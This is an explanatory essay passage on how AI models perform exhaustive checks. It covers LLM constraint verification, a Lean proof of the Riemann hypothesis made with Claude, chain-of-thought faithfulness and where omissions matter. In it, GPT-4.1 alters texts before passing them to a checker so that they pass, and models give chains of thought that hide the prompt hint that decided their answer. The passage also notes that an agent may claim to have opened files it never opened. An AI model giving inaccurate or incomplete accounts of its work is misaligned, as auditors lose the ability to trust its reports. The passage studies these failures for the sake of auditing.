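Telling GPT-4.1 to check each constraint mainly made it stricter. Its d′, which measures how well it tells good texts from bad ones regardless of how strict it is, fell from about 1.7 to 1.5, while the full system reached 3.3. If 10% of the texts were bad, the full system would cut the share of bad texts among those accepted from about 8% to 0.6%. The gain was smaller for DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the test that the researchers describe as a reasoning model. Even within the system, it wrongly rejected many good texts on constraints such as tone.

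With GPT-4.1, the full system accepted 23 bad texts, in each case because the model had altered the text while passing it to the checking program and the altered version met the constraints. A program that copied the text directly would avoid this. None of the 23 errors came from a missing constraint, but the researchers had built the instructions from explicit constraints, which are easier to list than the conditions in an ordinary request.

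The weaker GPT-4o-mini made errors in listing the constraints for 86 of the 820 instructions, or about 10%. It also often chose the wrong kind of check, such as searching for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education. With this model, the system did worse than a direct judgment.

### A proof that leaves no case out

The Riemann hypothesis is a "none" claim, because it means that the zeta function has no zeros off a certain line, apart from some well-understood ones. Computers had found trillions of zeros on the line, but no number of them could rule out one elsewhere. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

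The next day, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the files was exactly the one in Mathlib.
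- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Another possible gap was an assumption hidden in the files, since Lean lets authors add axioms without proving them. Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The independent checkers matter because Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let versions up to 4.33.1 accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled Alpöge's files with version 4.33.1, but two independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

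Lean's checker rejects a proof by cases if a case is missing. A model working with the checker can therefore overlook a case, get an error and fill the gap. Anthropic's account of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes this kind of work on 29,511 theorems, each stored with its proof only after the proof had passed the checker. Models can thus produce exhaustive arguments at this scale when a program enforces completeness, but the proofs are not evidence that a model would notice the same gaps without the program.

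A complete proof can also be hard for people to follow. A day after the certification, Rubinstein's explanation of the Riemann proof ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

### The chain of thought as an audit record

A chain of thought has the opposite problem, because people can read it but it may leave out what decided the answer. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie tested this in *Correct but Incomplete*, a study for the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR). They asked six open models questions about arithmetic, science and general facts, with and without a hint in the prompt that presented the right answer as the user's guess. Two of the models were small distillations of DeepSeek-R1, and the other four were ordinary language models.

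The researchers examined 180 chains of thought in which the model had been wrong without the guess in its prompt and right with it. In 173 of them, the model never mentioned the guess, and in 87 of those, it gave a logically valid argument for the right answer. A reader of those 87 would find no error and no sign that the prompt had contained the answer.

The study compared only prompts with and without the guess, so some answers may have changed for other reasons. Llama 3.1, for example, gained just 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic from having the answer in the prompt. One researcher classified all the chains, and the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As Richards and colleagues point out, the results establish that such omissions occur, but not how often in normal use.

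A chain of thought is therefore more useful for finding errors in an exhaustive check than for confirming that the check was complete. A reader can correct a misstated condition, but the words "all 50 conditions checked" don't establish that the model checked all 50.

Richards and colleagues recommend recording actions, such as searches and calculations, because the system carried these out. A log of opened files can show that an agent never opened a document, even if the agent says in its final message that it did. The log can't show that the agent understood the documents it opened. For the final decision, an auditor would also need a list of the required conditions from a source other than the model, and the evidence for each one.

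### Where an omission matters

When an unnoticed error could do serious harm and a formal method can express the condition being checked, Yin considers using that method mandatory. When no formal method can express it, Yin says a person should review the result and users should know that the check can't guarantee completeness.

Requirements for software and documents can often be checked partly by a program and partly by a person. The program can count words or test whether a file has every required field, while the person judges the tone. Eligibility rules are often easy to write as a program, but the program needs a complete record of the applicant. Bad applications may also be common, and then even a moderate rate of false acceptance would let many through.

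Contraindications need particular care, because a drug that is suitable in every respect but one may harm a patient. If a test result is missing, it could have been abnormal. In Yin's appendicitis example, a program calculated the Alvarado score, which adds points for symptoms and test results. When some of these were missing, the program returned the range of possible scores. For one fictional patient the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis. For another it was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing result was.

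A missing step in a proof can invalidate everything that depends on it, and a second model reviewing the proof may not notice the gap. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* also tested a cheaper checker that used gpt-oss-120b to judge completeness. In one comparison, the checker made 13 errors, and in 10 of them it approved a solution that omitted an important step. A formal proof avoids this risk if it proves the intended theorem, but most mathematical writing is not in a formal language such as Lean.

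Omissions matter much less when a person will rework the draft, when a single failed condition is enough to reject something, or when any one good answer will do. For example, a tenant who needs one flat loses little if a search misses nine others, as long as the flat it finds meets all three requirements.
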